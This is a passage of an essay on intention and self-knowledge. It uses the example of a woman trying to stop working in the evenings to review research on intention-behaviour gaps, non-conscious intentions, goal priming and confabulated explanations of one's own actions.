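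Her answer is therefore good evidence of what she intends when she gives it, but much weaker evidence of what she intended before. If her partner asks, "What have you been trying to achieve all these months?", Dana may consider what would be worth pursuing, decide on free evenings, and sincerely say so. She has then formed an intention, but the old resolution about clients may have guided her until that moment.

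Dana's authority can also fail later the same evening. At nine o'clock she is in the position of Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, whom Moran discusses. The gambler has sincerely resolved to give up gambling, but at the table he finds that the resolution doesn't stop him. He can treat the resolution as a fact about himself and ask how likely it is to hold, but a resolution does nothing unless he continues to stand by it.

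Victoria McGeer puts more weight on what happens after someone has spoken. In essays such as *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007), she argues that people make their descriptions of themselves true partly by acting to fit them. Once Dana has said she is going to stop, she has a new reason to close the laptop, because otherwise she will owe her partner an explanation. On this view, she can also lose her authority. If she says "I'm stopping" fifty times and never stops, others have good reason to disregard her next announcement, even if she sincerely decides to stop each time.

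Some evidence supports McGeer. When Williams, Block and Fitzsimons (2006) asked students about their intentions to exercise, the share who reported exercising two months later rose from 14% to 26%. The students reported their own exercise, so some may have changed their answers, rather than their exercise, to match what they had said. Other results point the other way. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes work by Gollwitzer and colleagues on intentions that serve an identity goal. People were less likely to act on such an intention when others took notice of it, apparently because they already felt like the kind of person they wanted to be. If Dana's friends admire her for guarding her evenings, she may feel less need to guard them.

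### How well do stated intentions predict behaviour?

Psychologists have been comparing intentions with later behaviour for about fifty years. *Impact of Goal Priority and Goal Conflict on the Intention-Health Behavior Relationship* (Conner, Abraham and colleagues, 2016) is a typical study. Students rated from 1 to 7 how definitely they intended to exercise vigorously at least three times a week for the next two weeks, then reported two weeks later how much they had exercised. Such studies therefore measure stated intentions. The questionnaires were anonymous, so the students had little reason to try to impress anyone else, though they could still flatter themselves.

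The best-known estimate comes from Sheeran's *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002), which combined ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies. The average correlation between intention and later behaviour was .53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in stated intention accounted for about 28% of the differences in behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 68 of every 100 people with stronger intentions than average will also do more than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

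Newer estimates are lower. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, averaged six meta-analyses covering 465 studies and got a correlation of .42, or about 64 people in 100. The newest single meta-analysis, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025), found .41 for exercise across 109 samples and 47,548 people. The correlations behind that average ranged from slightly below zero to .77. The meta-analysis also didn't require studies to measure intention before behaviour, so some participants may have been describing what they already did.

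Past behaviour explains part of the correlation, since people who exercise tend to intend to go on exercising. When researchers took past behaviour into account, the average correlation across 239 studies fell to .22. Conner and Norman still count this as a medium-to-large effect by the usual standards, but intention explains only about 5% of the remaining differences in behaviour. If Dana is like the people in these studies, someone who knows what she did on the last thirty evenings will learn only a little about tonight by asking what she intends.

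Correlations can't show that intentions cause behaviour, so some researchers have tried to change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour follows. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which a randomly chosen group ended up with stronger intentions than a control group. Later reviews did the same for exercise (Rhodes and Dickau, 2012) and for exercise and healthy eating (McDermott and colleagues, 2016). In the table, *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The percentages are the share of the control group that the average treated person surpassed, again assuming bell curves.

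| Review | Experiments | Change in intention | Change in behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | *d* = 0.66 (75%) | *d* = 0.36 (64%) |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | *d* = 0.45 (67%) | *d* = 0.15 (56%) |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | *d* = 0.64 (74%) | *d* = 0.41 (66%) |

If the treatment had done nothing, the average treated person would have surpassed 50% of the control group. So strengthening an intention seems to change behaviour, but by less than it changes the intention. Intention alone may not explain even this smaller effect, because Webb and Sheeran found 15 further experiments in which behaviour changed (*d* = 0.20) although intentions hardly did (*d* = 0.07). Some of the treatments may have worked by making people more confident that they could act.

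Several conditions that weaken the link between intention and behaviour apply to Dana. Changing people's intentions had less effect on their behaviour in circumstances that favour habits, such as doing the same thing often in the same place. Intentions also predict behaviour much better when they are stable. Conner and Norman cite a correlation of .60 among people with more stable intentions and .27 among those with less stable ones. In the student study, intentions predicted exercise better among students who gave it priority over their other goals, and Dana has never said what she would give up for her evenings.

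Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the cross‐section* that researchers often compare an intention with the wrong behaviour. Someone who intends "to exercise regularly" hasn't said how many minutes she will exercise this week, so comparing the two makes intentions look less predictive than they are. Dana's "stop working in the evenings" is also vague about whether she means from tonight or from next month, and whether reading one message on her phone counts.

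They also warn against applying group figures to individuals. People with stronger intentions may exercise more than others, even though a given person exercises just as much in weeks when she hardly intends to. Intentions also change quickly. In one study that Jekauc and colleagues cite, 71% of the variation in daily intentions to be active came from day-to-day changes within each person, and the rest came from differences between people.

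### "She didn't do it, so she never meant it"

Another evening at the laptop is only weak evidence that Dana never intended to stop, though her partner may conclude that she didn't. Sheeran and Webb estimate that people act on their intentions about half the time. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (Rhodes and de Bruijn, 2013) found that 48% of people who intended to exercise at the recommended level did not. A later meta-analysis, summarised in *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity* (Jackson, 2023), put the figure at 47.6%. Very few people who didn't intend to exercise did so anyway, so a stated lack of intention to exercise predicts behaviour better than a stated intention does.

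Suppose that 100 people in Dana's position say they will stop tonight, that 80 of them mean it, and that half of those 80 succeed while everyone else fails. Then 60 people open their laptops, and 40 of them meant what they said. Before the evening, Dana's partner should have been 80% confident that she was sincere. After she fails, that confidence should drop to about 67%, so it is still more likely than not that she meant it.

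Repeated failure may be stronger evidence. If each evening were like a fresh toss of a coin, then after four evenings only 5 of the 80 sincere people would have failed every time, along with all 20 of the others. The partner's confidence should then be 20%. But Dana's evenings are probably not independent of one another. If the same habit or the same anxious client defeats her every time, the people who failed on Monday will mostly fail on Thursday as well, and four failures show little more than one. (The real success rate among sincere people may also be higher than half, because the studies count everyone who states an intention, including any who don't mean it.)

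The partner needs evidence that separates insincerity from the other explanations.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She forgot | A reminder just before nine is enough to stop her | She opens the laptop with the reminder in front of her |
| She had no opportunity | A client's website had crashed, and her contract obliged her to fix it | She works just as much on quiet nights |
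| Her will was weak | She knows she is breaking her resolution, and is glad when her partner hides the laptop | She sees nothing to regret |
| She changed her mind | She can say when and why she dropped the plan | Next morning she says she is still going to stop |
| She never intended to stop | She made no arrangements and resists any help | She had told clients she would be unreachable after seven |

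People forget their intentions more often than they might expect. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which young, healthy participants had to carry out an intention after a delay of only five seconds. 8% forgot, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. At nine o'clock Dana is tired and thinking about other things. She intends not to do something, and she can fail just by doing what she always does.

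A lack of preparation is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because even people who strongly intend to use a condom often fail to make sure they have one. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Why Do Even Strong Intenders Sometimes Fail to Act?*, studied only people who gave the highest possible intention scores, since some of them also fail to act on their intentions.

Research on if-then plans provides better evidence that many people who fail did mean what they said. Across 94 studies, people who added such a plan to their intention did considerably better than people who had only the intention (*d* = 0.65). A plan such as "if it is nine o'clock, then I will put the laptop in the hall cupboard" gives Dana no new reason to want her evenings free. If it works, the most likely explanation is that she already intended to stop and needed help doing so. Making the plan might also strengthen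 her intention, so the test isn't perfect, but it is much fairer than counting her lapses.

A change of mind is harder to detect, because it may not last. At breakfast Dana could be settled on stopping, then decide at nine that tonight is an exception, and be settled on stopping again the next morning. Sheeran and Webb describe people who talk themselves out of their intentions like this when something tempting is at hand. If this is what happens, Dana's statement was true each morning when she made it, whether or not the later decision should be able to overrule the earlier one. Her partner is then wrong to say that she never meant it.

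## Can an intention be non-conscious?

Dana keeps opening the laptop, even though she may mean it every time she says she is going to stop. Perhaps her old resolution to answer every client the same day still guides her at nine o'clock without her being conscious of it. Philosophers disagree about whether an intention can work like that. Pacherie reports in *Conscious Intentions* that many of them think we must be aware of whatever we do intentionally, and therefore take intentions to be conscious by nature. Carruthers holds that no intention is ever conscious. Some of this disagreement is about words, since calling an intention non-conscious can mean any of four things.

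### Four claims about awareness

The weakest claim is that the agent isn't attending to the intention but could report it. Donald Davidson's example is a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. He may be thinking about something else, but he can say what he is doing if asked. Schlosser, in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action*, explains that on the standard philosophical view this is enough for the cook to be acting intentionally. Schlosser adds a condition, because we readily accept the example on the assumption that the cook has seasoned many stews before and sometimes consciously meant to. Dana meets this condition, since she made her resolution consciously, but it is less clear that she could still report it.

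A person may also not know what triggered her intention. Dana could know that she intends to work tonight without knowing that a client's logo on an envelope in the hall triggered that intention. *Non-conscious processes in changing health-related behaviour* calls a behaviour non-conscious when the person is unaware of the causal link between a stimulus and what she does. That definition concerns only the trigger, so it can apply to an intention that the person could describe in detail.

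A much stronger claim is that the agent can't report the intention even when she tries. Some representations that guide action are certainly like this. Carruthers gives the example of a tennis player receiving a serve at over 125 miles an hour. The ball reaches him in about half a second, and what he sees takes almost that long to become conscious, so a faster visual system has to guide most of his stroke. Pacherie calls representations of roughly this kind "motor intentions" and thinks people may not always have access to them. But these representations are about how to move an arm and last only a moment, so they don't show that someone could have a resolution about her clients for years without being able to report it.

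Sigmund Freud further claimed that something actively keeps certain wishes out of awareness because the person finds them unacceptable. In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Life* (1901), he discusses the president of the Austrian lower house, who opened a sitting by declaring it closed. Freud took the slip to express a wish that the sitting were already over. A Freudian might suggest that Dana works at night to avoid her partner but can't admit this to herself.

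| Claim about Dana's intention | Evidence it needs | What isn't enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She isn't attending to it | She reports it promptly when someone asks | She was thinking about something else |
| She doesn't know what triggers it | Removing the cue changes what she does, and she doesn't notice the connection | She can't explain her evenings |
| She can't report it | Careful questions fail to bring it out, while her behaviour shows that it is still at work | She didn't mention it |
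| Something keeps it from her awareness | She fails to recall it because of what it is about, and recalls it once it no longer troubles her | She denies having it |

Even the weakest claim is hard to establish, because Dana may form an intention only when someone asks what she intends. Her partner would do better to ask whether she remembers resolving to answer everybody the same day, and whether she ever gave that up. The strongest claim requires ruling out ordinary forgetting. If Dana easily recalls harmless resolutions from the same year but can't recall this one, that is some evidence that its subject affects her recall. Her denial is not evidence for the claim if the investigator would also have counted an admission as confirming it.

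### Carruthers's argument that no intention is conscious

In *The Illusion of Conscious Thought* (2017), Carruthers argues that decisions, judgments and intentions are always unconscious, whichever of two leading accounts of consciousness is right. On one account, a mental state is conscious if it is in working memory, the small store that makes information available for reasoning, deciding and speaking. On the other, it is conscious if the person knows about it directly, without having to interpret herself.

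In *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, an interview with Ayan, Carruthers explains why intentions fail both tests. Working memory contains only sensory material, such as images and the words people say silently to themselves. An intention has no look or sound, so it never enters working memory. People also don't know their intentions directly, but infer them from these images and words. When Dana silently says to herself, "I'm going to stop tonight", the sentence is conscious. She then interprets it as a sign of what she intends, much as her partner would if she said it aloud, though she has more evidence than her partner does.

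A person interprets her own mind so quickly that she doesn't notice doing it. Carruthers suggests that people automatically assume that others know their own minds, because communication would be very slow if a listener had to work out whether the speaker had misread herself. They make the same assumption about themselves. An Oxford University Press essay describes how someone can "hear" herself deciding when the words "I'll do it now" come to mind, although her access to the decision behind them is indirect.

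Carruthers also argues, as Shepherd sets out in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, that a real decision must lead to action without further practical reasoning, and that no conscious event does this. Dana's inner sentence is not a decision by this standard. It affects what she does only if unconscious processes interpret it as meaning that she has decided, and combine this with her standing desire to do whatever she has decided. Her intention forms at that point, after the sentence. Vierkant, in *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?*, notes that Carruthers is relying on an assumption common among philosophers, that a person acquires an intention by settling the question of what to do.

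He doesn't conclude that conscious thinking is useless. Conscious reflection affects behaviour, and he thinks people can be free and responsible if they act for their own reasons, conscious or not.

### Can deciding be conscious?

Shepherd argues only that Carruthers hasn't shown that decisions aren't conscious, and doesn't claim to prove that they are. Much of the dispute is about whether people are wrong about having made a decision, or only about why they made it. Shepherd imagines a father, Dan, who has two children and one ice cream sandwich left. Dan says he will give it to the more deserving child, pictures his daughter's delight, and gives it to her. He may be wrong that she deserved it more, and unaware that she is his favourite, but he can still have been conscious of deciding to give it to her.

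Carruthers cites two experiments as evidence that people can be mistaken about their own decisions. In one, by Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992), people heard a click and chose which index finger to move, while a magnetic pulse stimulated one side of the brain's motor area. Of those who moved within a fifth of a second, 80% moved the finger on the opposite side from the pulse, and they noticed no influence. Carruthers concludes that the pulse moved the finger and the participants only thought they had decided. Shepherd objects that the pulse changed which finger they favoured but didn't produce every movement, and that it had no such effect on people who took longer. The pulse may have influenced a choice they had nearly made. The published results also don't record what the participants said about deciding.

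The other is by Wegner and Wheatley (1999). A participant and an assistant of the experimenters moved a cursor together across a screen of small pictures, and the assistant sometimes secretly forced it to stop. Participants rated how far they had intended each stop, from 0 to 100. They rated forced stops at about 44 if they had heard the name of the pictured object 30 seconds earlier, and about 60 if they had heard it five seconds earlier. They rated unforced stops at only about 56. Shepherd reasonably takes this to show that the set-up left people unsure what they had done. We can't infer from their confusion that someone who puts down her laptop and leaves the room is wrong to think she decided to.

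Shepherd replies to the argument from the job of a decision that nobody needs an extra desire to do what she has decided, because being ready to carry out a plan is already part of intending it. He also asks what would follow if Carruthers were right about the mechanism. In his example, someone says to herself, "I'll get off the couch in five seconds", and this makes it 90% likely that her unconscious processes will form the intention. Shepherd thinks we might then count her conscious assent as part of a conscious decision, even though it didn't produce the intention on its own. This seems right to me only as a proposal about how to use the word "decision", since Carruthers could accept every fact in the example.

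In *Against Unconscious Volition*, Bayne (2024) takes the opposite view from Carruthers. He distinguishes an intention, which a person can keep while she is asleep, from a volition, which starts and guides what she is doing now. He accepts that intentions needn't be conscious, but argues that volitions must be. In his view, a volition belongs to the person, not just to some part of her brain, so it has to be available to whatever coordinates her beliefs and aims. He thinks only conscious representations are available in this way.

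Bayne supports this with anarchic hand syndrome, in which a brain injury leaves one hand performing purposeful movements that the patient doesn't want. The hand may lift a cup of tea to her lips although she knows the tea is too hot, and she has to hold that hand back with the other. Something unconscious is guiding the hand towards an outcome, but Bayne denies that it is a volition, because it takes no account of what she believes or wants. His conclusion depends on the premise that only conscious representations can take part in coordination. Anyone who thinks that a non-conscious goal can draw on a person's beliefs will reject that premise, so the question is partly empirical.

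Benjamin Libet's experiments from the 1980s don't settle whether an intention can be non-conscious. He asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to note when they first felt the decision or urge. A slow build-up of electrical activity began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported first feeling the decision or urge only about 200 milliseconds before it. Some philosophers infer that the decision was unconscious for the first 350 milliseconds. Bayne replies that the early activity may be an urge or an artefact of averaging recordings backwards from the moment of movement. Even if the early activity were a decision, we could infer little about a resolution Dana made years ago from a third of a second of unawareness.

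### Stated and non-conscious intentions on Carruthers's view

If Carruthers is right, Dana's old resolution and her new intention to stop are both non-conscious, so calling the resolution non-conscious doesn't distinguish them. The sentence "I'm going to stop" is conscious, but it is only her stated intention, and she can have either the sentence or the intention without the other.

But Dana can still know about an intention that isn't itself conscious, if she interprets herself correctly. The useful contrast is then between intentions she recognises and can state, and intentions she has missed or misread. If she mistakes her unease about unanswered messages for worry about a deadline, she has misread herself, and a friend's suggestion might correct her. Her partner's practical question also still applies, because it was about whether Dana knows she has the resolution, not whether the resolution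 is in working memory.

Carruthers's view makes Dana's announcements of her intentions more fallible. Moran thinks she can settle what she intends by making up her mind, but on Carruthers's view she may sincerely say "I've decided" and be wrong, because the unconscious process that should have formed the intention never did. Both views allow that an intention she can't report could guide her, and we can ask for evidence of it without first deciding which theory of consciousness is true.

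### Goals that a cue sets off

The psychologist John Bargh's auto-motive model describes how such an intention might arise. When someone repeatedly pursues the same goal in the same kind of situation, the two become linked in her mind. Later the situation alone activates the goal, which guides her behaviour without her having chosen it. *How automatic activation of emotion regulation influences experiencing negative emotions* applies the model to feelings and suggests that a goal of staying calm can become active in the same way.

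A habit cue triggers a particular response, whereas in Bargh's model the cue activates a goal, and the person then does whatever she believes will serve that goal in the circumstances. Suppose Dana is on a train at nine o'clock and can't open her laptop. If nine o'clock activates her goal of answering clients, she could use her phone instead. If it only triggers opening the laptop, we would not expect her to switch to the phone. Schlosser points out that rude or helpful behaviour is usually flexible in this way, because what counts as rude depends on the situation.

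Huang and Bargh (2014), in *The Selfish Goal*, develop the idea into a general theory of behaviour. The name echoes Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene", and they use "selfish" as a metaphor. An active goal promotes its own end state, whether or not that is good for the person overall. They make four predictions:

- Goals can guide behaviour without awareness or conscious control.
- The most active goal changes what the person notices and does, in ways that favour its completion.
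- Conscious and unconscious goal pursuit have much the same structure, because the conscious kind evolved from the unconscious kind.
- A person's behaviour over time can look inconsistent, because different goals guide it at different times.

On this theory, Dana needn't be a hypocrite. At breakfast, the goal of free evenings is active and she plans a walk. At nine that night, the goal of answering clients becomes active instead, and an unread message seems more important than it did twelve hours earlier. But this inconsistency is poor evidence for the theory, since a habit, a change of mind or a weak will would also produce it.

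In *Are there really autonomous “unconscious” goals that drive behavior?*, Srinivasan (2014) questions whether unconscious goals operate independently of conscious ones. He describes a person as a hierarchy of control loops, with conscious goals at the higher levels and smaller loops nested within them. What looks like an independent unconscious goal might then be a lower loop serving a conscious goal, as when Dana's fingers correct a typing error while she thinks about what to tell the client.

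### The priming experiments and their replications

Much of the evidence for Bargh's model comes from priming, in which experimenters expose people to words or images to activate a related idea. Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2001) reported five such experiments in *The Automated Will*. In the first, people solved a word-search puzzle that contained either words about achievement, such as "strive" and "attain", or neutral words. In the puzzles that followed, those who had seen achievement words found 26 words on average, and the others found 21.5.

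Two of the experiments tested for signs of a goal rather than just better performance. When a voice over an intercom told people to stop working, 57% of those primed with achievement words carried on, compared with 22% of the others. When people could either return to an interrupted word task or rate cartoons, 66% of the primed group returned to the task, compared with 32% of the others. In another experiment, which used a fishing game, priming people with words about cooperation led them to put more fish back for everyone. Their later ratings of how hard they had tried to cooperate didn't match what they had done, whereas the ratings of people explicitly told to cooperate did.

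Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated the performance experiments. With 98 people, they found no effect of achievement words, and the averages differed slightly in the opposite direction. Bargh's group had found a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so Harris and colleagues added one and tested 66 more people, but again found no effect. They didn't repeat the tests of persistence and resumption.

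Meta-analyses give a more favourable average. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combined 133 studies that used words to prime behaviour and found an effect of about *d* = 0.33, which puts the average primed person above about 63% of the control group. The effects were larger when people valued the behaviour or goal, as one would expect if priming sometimes works through goals. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 351 studies, including some with primes such as money or religion, and found *d* = 0.37.

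These averages and the failed replications are compatible. If the true effect is *d* = 0.33, an experiment needs about 290 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Assuming two equal groups, Harris and colleagues had a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting it in their first experiment and about a one-in-four chance in their second. The chance that both experiments would miss a real effect of that size was therefore nearly half. *The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation*, a replication study, concludes that earlier experiments probably overestimated the effect and that only large ones can test it properly.

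A meta-analysis can also be wrong in the same direction as the studies in it, particularly if successes were published and failures were not. The dispute continues in workplace research, which *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* criticises for both of those problems. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* replies with an average of *d* = 0.44 across 43 effects, almost the same as an earlier estimate of 0.45. It added only three studies, all laboratory experiments that measured results within minutes of the prime, so the new figure adds little to what we know about priming in an ordinary working day.

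Even a reliable priming effect may not involve a goal the person cannot report. In Bargh's puzzle experiment, the participants were already consciously trying to find words. Bargh's group proposed in 2001 that priming can add an unconscious goal to the conscious one. The philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2014 that priming in such experiments only modulates an action the person is already performing. Schlosser finds Levy's reading plausible for many of the classic results, though less so where primes led people to help or cooperate. *The Automated Will* asked about awareness in the fishing game, but people can misjudge how hard they tried while still knowing that they were trying.

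*The Addict in Us all* describes a different method, which Henk Aarts and Ruud Custers used. They paired a goal with something pleasant, too briefly for people to notice. People then said they wanted to pursue the goal more, and in later studies their behaviour matched. If they could say that they wanted it, they were aware of the want and unaware only of its source.

The question is also harder to answer because psychologists define "goal" in different ways. Schlosser notes that some define it as a representation of a desired state, which is closer to a desire, and others as something a person is committed to, which is closer to an intention. A word puzzle that makes someone keener to do well may therefore strengthen a desire without producing an intention.

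The evidence still supports the claim that cues can influence people's behaviour, probably by a modest amount on average, even when people don't connect the two. There is some evidence that this influence can work through goals. There is much weaker evidence that people can act on a lasting intention they can't report, and experiments using a few minutes of word puzzles could hardly provide it.

### Telling an intention from a habit or an urge

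To show that Dana's resolution still influences her behaviour, one would have to rule out that a habit or a passing urge alone brings her to the laptop. It would help to see whether she persists, resumes after an interruption, and switches to another means when the usual one fails.

| Change to Dana's evening | If an intention guides her | If it is a habit | If it is an urge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
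| She is at a friend's house at nine, with no laptop in sight | She looks for a chance to answer before midnight | Nothing happens | Nothing happens, or the feeling fades |
| A phone call interrupts her halfway through the messages, and she ends it in another room | She goes back and finishes | She goes back only if something triggers the routine again | She goes back only if the feeling returns |
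| The laptop is at the repair shop | She answers by phone, or asks a colleague to | She reaches for it and then does something else | She does whatever brings relief soonest |

No single result is decisive. She might return to the messages because she sees the laptop on her way to bed, and she might use the phone because she has a phone habit too. But if she did what the second column predicts on many evenings, in unfamiliar places and by unfamiliar means, a habit would be a poor explanation. The devaluation test would add to the evidence, since an intention to get answers to clients should stop guiding her behaviour when no client will read them.

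People can hold back from acting on either an urge or an intention when the stakes are high, so their ability to resist doesn't show which one they have. Bayne describes someone who has resolved to avoid sugar but reaches for a doughnut at an office party. He would keep his hands in his pockets if he heard that it was poisoned or that a box of better ones was on its way. This distinguishes him from a patient with an anarchic hand, who can stop the hand only by restraining it.

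None of the tests in the table shows that Dana is unaware of her intention. To show that, someone would also have to question her. Asking beforehand may remind her of the resolution, but by the time she is asked afterwards, the interruption may already have reminded her.

### Alexander's buttons

Scott Alexander uses imaginary buttons to distinguish a dieter's urge for a cookie from a boy's wish to be an astronaut. The boy would press a button that made him an astronaut but refuse one that removed the wish. The dieter would refuse a button that gave him the cookie but press one that removed the urge. Alexander also proposes a memory test. If the dieter is distracted until he forgets the cookie, he won't be upset about it later, but if the boy is distracted until he misses the deadline for astronaut school, he will be angry.

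Dana is offered two buttons. The first would send every client a good answer without any work from her, and the second would remove her pull towards the laptop. If an intention to answer clients guides her, she should press the first, refuse the second, and be annoyed the next morning if a surprise visitor made her miss the messages. If an urge guides her instead, she should have no use for the first, welcome the second, and be glad the visitor came.

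But she might well press both buttons. A woman who feels bound by an old promise could want her clients to have their answers and also want to care less about them. The second button tests whether she endorses the pull, but a person can be settled on doing something she would be relieved to stop wanting. The first and third tests are better evidence of whether an outcome matters to her when the usual cue is absent.

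Imaginary buttons also favour conscious intentions, because Dana has to think about whether she would press one, and her answer is another stated intention. An unreportable intention might guide her at nine o'clock without influencing how she answers a hypothetical question at noon. A real substitute would be a fairer test. Her partner could hire an assistant to answer the evening messages, without discussing why, and see whether Dana leaves the laptop closed or starts checking the assistant's replies.

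Alexander concludes from the cookie example that the unconscious has tendencies, not preferences, and that we can no more negotiate with it than with a wildfire. The example shows only that one urge isn't a preference. A person has many unconscious processes. Some are reflexes, some are habits, and a few may represent outcomes and adjust to circumstances. It would be just as wrong to treat them as one hidden person with a consistent plan for Dana's evenings.

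The conscious side isn't a single agent either. At breakfast Dana can consciously want free evenings, satisfied clients and more money without noticing that she can't have all three. Huang and Bargh's model fits this better than a division into two minds, because it has many goals, each of which can be conscious or not. If the old resolution still guides Dana, it guides the same person who says she is going to stop.

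## How often do people invent explanations of their own actions?

When Dana says she is working because she has a deadline, her partner can't easily check whether that is the reason. To show that an explanation is confabulated, someone has to know what caused the action, and in daily life hardly anybody does. Experimenters therefore arrange the cause themselves. They change one thing about a situation, measure how much people's behaviour changes, and ask the people why they acted as they did.

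### Stockings and detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiments of this kind. In one, what looked like a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for a reason. When he suggested that position had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

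None of these people could have been right that their pair was better made. But the experimenters had to compare choices across the whole group to see that position mattered, and they discovered this by accident, after failing to influence what people chose with the smell of the garments.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight tests like this, learning a related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. They could still recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. Instead, they said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box.

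It is hard to say how many of them were wrong. If 20 students in 100 name Tide after learning the pair, and 10 would have named it anyway, then "my mother uses Tide" may be true for about half of those who say it. The experimenters know that some of the explanations leave out a cause, but not which ones.

People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Readers found the scene equally moving with or without a description of the baby's messy crib, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the scene more moving. Students who hadn't read it made similar predictions about its effect. The readers seem to have answered from a general idea of what makes writing moving, which an outsider could have done just as well.

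Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Norman Maier from 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Most tied a weight to a cord within 45 seconds and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. Some had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had shown did not help. All of them said the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had.

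### A shovel and a swapped photograph

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to control his epilepsy. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controls speech in most people, and a snowy scene to the right half. Asked to point to matching pictures, he chose a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The experimenters thought his explanation for the shovel was wrong, because the obvious reason to choose it was the snow, which only the right half had seen. *Making sense of one's actions in an explanatory vacuum* (Parks-Stamm, Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2010) cites a similar patient, whose right half received the command to walk. When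 the experimenter asked why the patient had got up, the patient said, "I wanted a soda".

These cases provide unusually good evidence of the real cause, but later work suggests that the two halves of the brain are less completely separated than they seemed. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two split-brain patients who could say whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, although they couldn't compare things shown on opposite sides. If information crosses over in some patients, an experimenter can't assume that the speaking half knew nothing. A single remark also doesn't show how sure the patient was, and he may have been offering his best guess to a person who obviously wanted an answer.

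People with intact brains will explain choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials they used a card trick to swap in the other one. As Gantman, Adriaanse and colleagues (2017) report in *Why did I do that?*, a review of such research, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps, or about a quarter if we include people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The rest readily explained the choice, and their explanations were as detailed, specific and emotional as those for faces they had really chosen.

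Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. Some of the explanations must have been wrong, as when a man explained his choice by praising the woman's earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. But a reason like "she has a kind face" could have been true of both women, so the share of unnoticed swaps doesn't measure how many explanations were false. Missing the swap is also a different mistake from misjudging one's reasons, since few people expect a researcher to trick them by switching the photographs.

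### When the hidden cause is a goal

A shelf position, a hint and a card trick are all outside influences, but Dana's partner suspects that one of Dana's own aims is keeping her at the laptop while she thinks the reason is a deadline. Bar-Anan, Wilson and Hassin (2010) tried to produce this kind of mistake in the four studies of *Inaccurate self-knowledge formation as a result of automatic behavior*.

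In the first experiment, 62 male students read a story about a night in a pub. In one version, Elliott walks Nicole home and asks whether he can come in. In the other, he watches people dance. Then, in what the students took for a separate project, each prepared to choose between two online tutors, Jessica and Jason. One would teach ways to improve attention and the other how to prevent common illnesses, and the experimenters varied who taught which. Before anyone could choose, the experimenters faked a program crash. The students rated their interest in the topics before saying which tutor they had preferred, so they had less reason to invent an interest to look respectable.

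Students who had read the romantic version leaned more towards Jessica and reported more interest in whichever topic she was teaching. On a nine-point scale, they rated her topic 1.14 points above Jason's on average, while the other students rated it 0.13 points below. Of all the students, 96% mentioned only the topic when they explained their preference in their own words, and just one said the story had influenced him. The later studies varied the goal and the choice.

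| Study | Goal in the story or puzzle | What the experimenters measured | With the goal | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Meeting women | Preference for Jessica's session (1 to 8) | 5.83 | 4.77 |
| 2 | Meeting women | Preference for Jessica's session (1 to 8) | 6.03 | 5.09 |
| 3 | Helping | Share choosing a word game that helped the researchers | 61% | 38% |
| 4 | Earning money | Share choosing a quiz with banknotes in its picture | 60% | 45% |

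None of the 76 students in the third study said they had chosen a game because it let them help. Those whose word-search puzzle had contained words such as "donate" and "kind" instead reported liking the type of game that happened to come with the chance to help. Embarrassment might explain why only one man in the first two studies admitted to a romantic motive, but it can't explain this result, because wanting to help is a respectable reason.

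Even if these results are sound, they don't show that most of the explanations were false. In the third study, 38% of the students who hadn't seen the helping words chose the helping game. If the words discouraged nobody from choosing it, they changed the choice of about 23 students in 100, and more than half of those who chose the helping game after seeing the words would have chosen it anyway.

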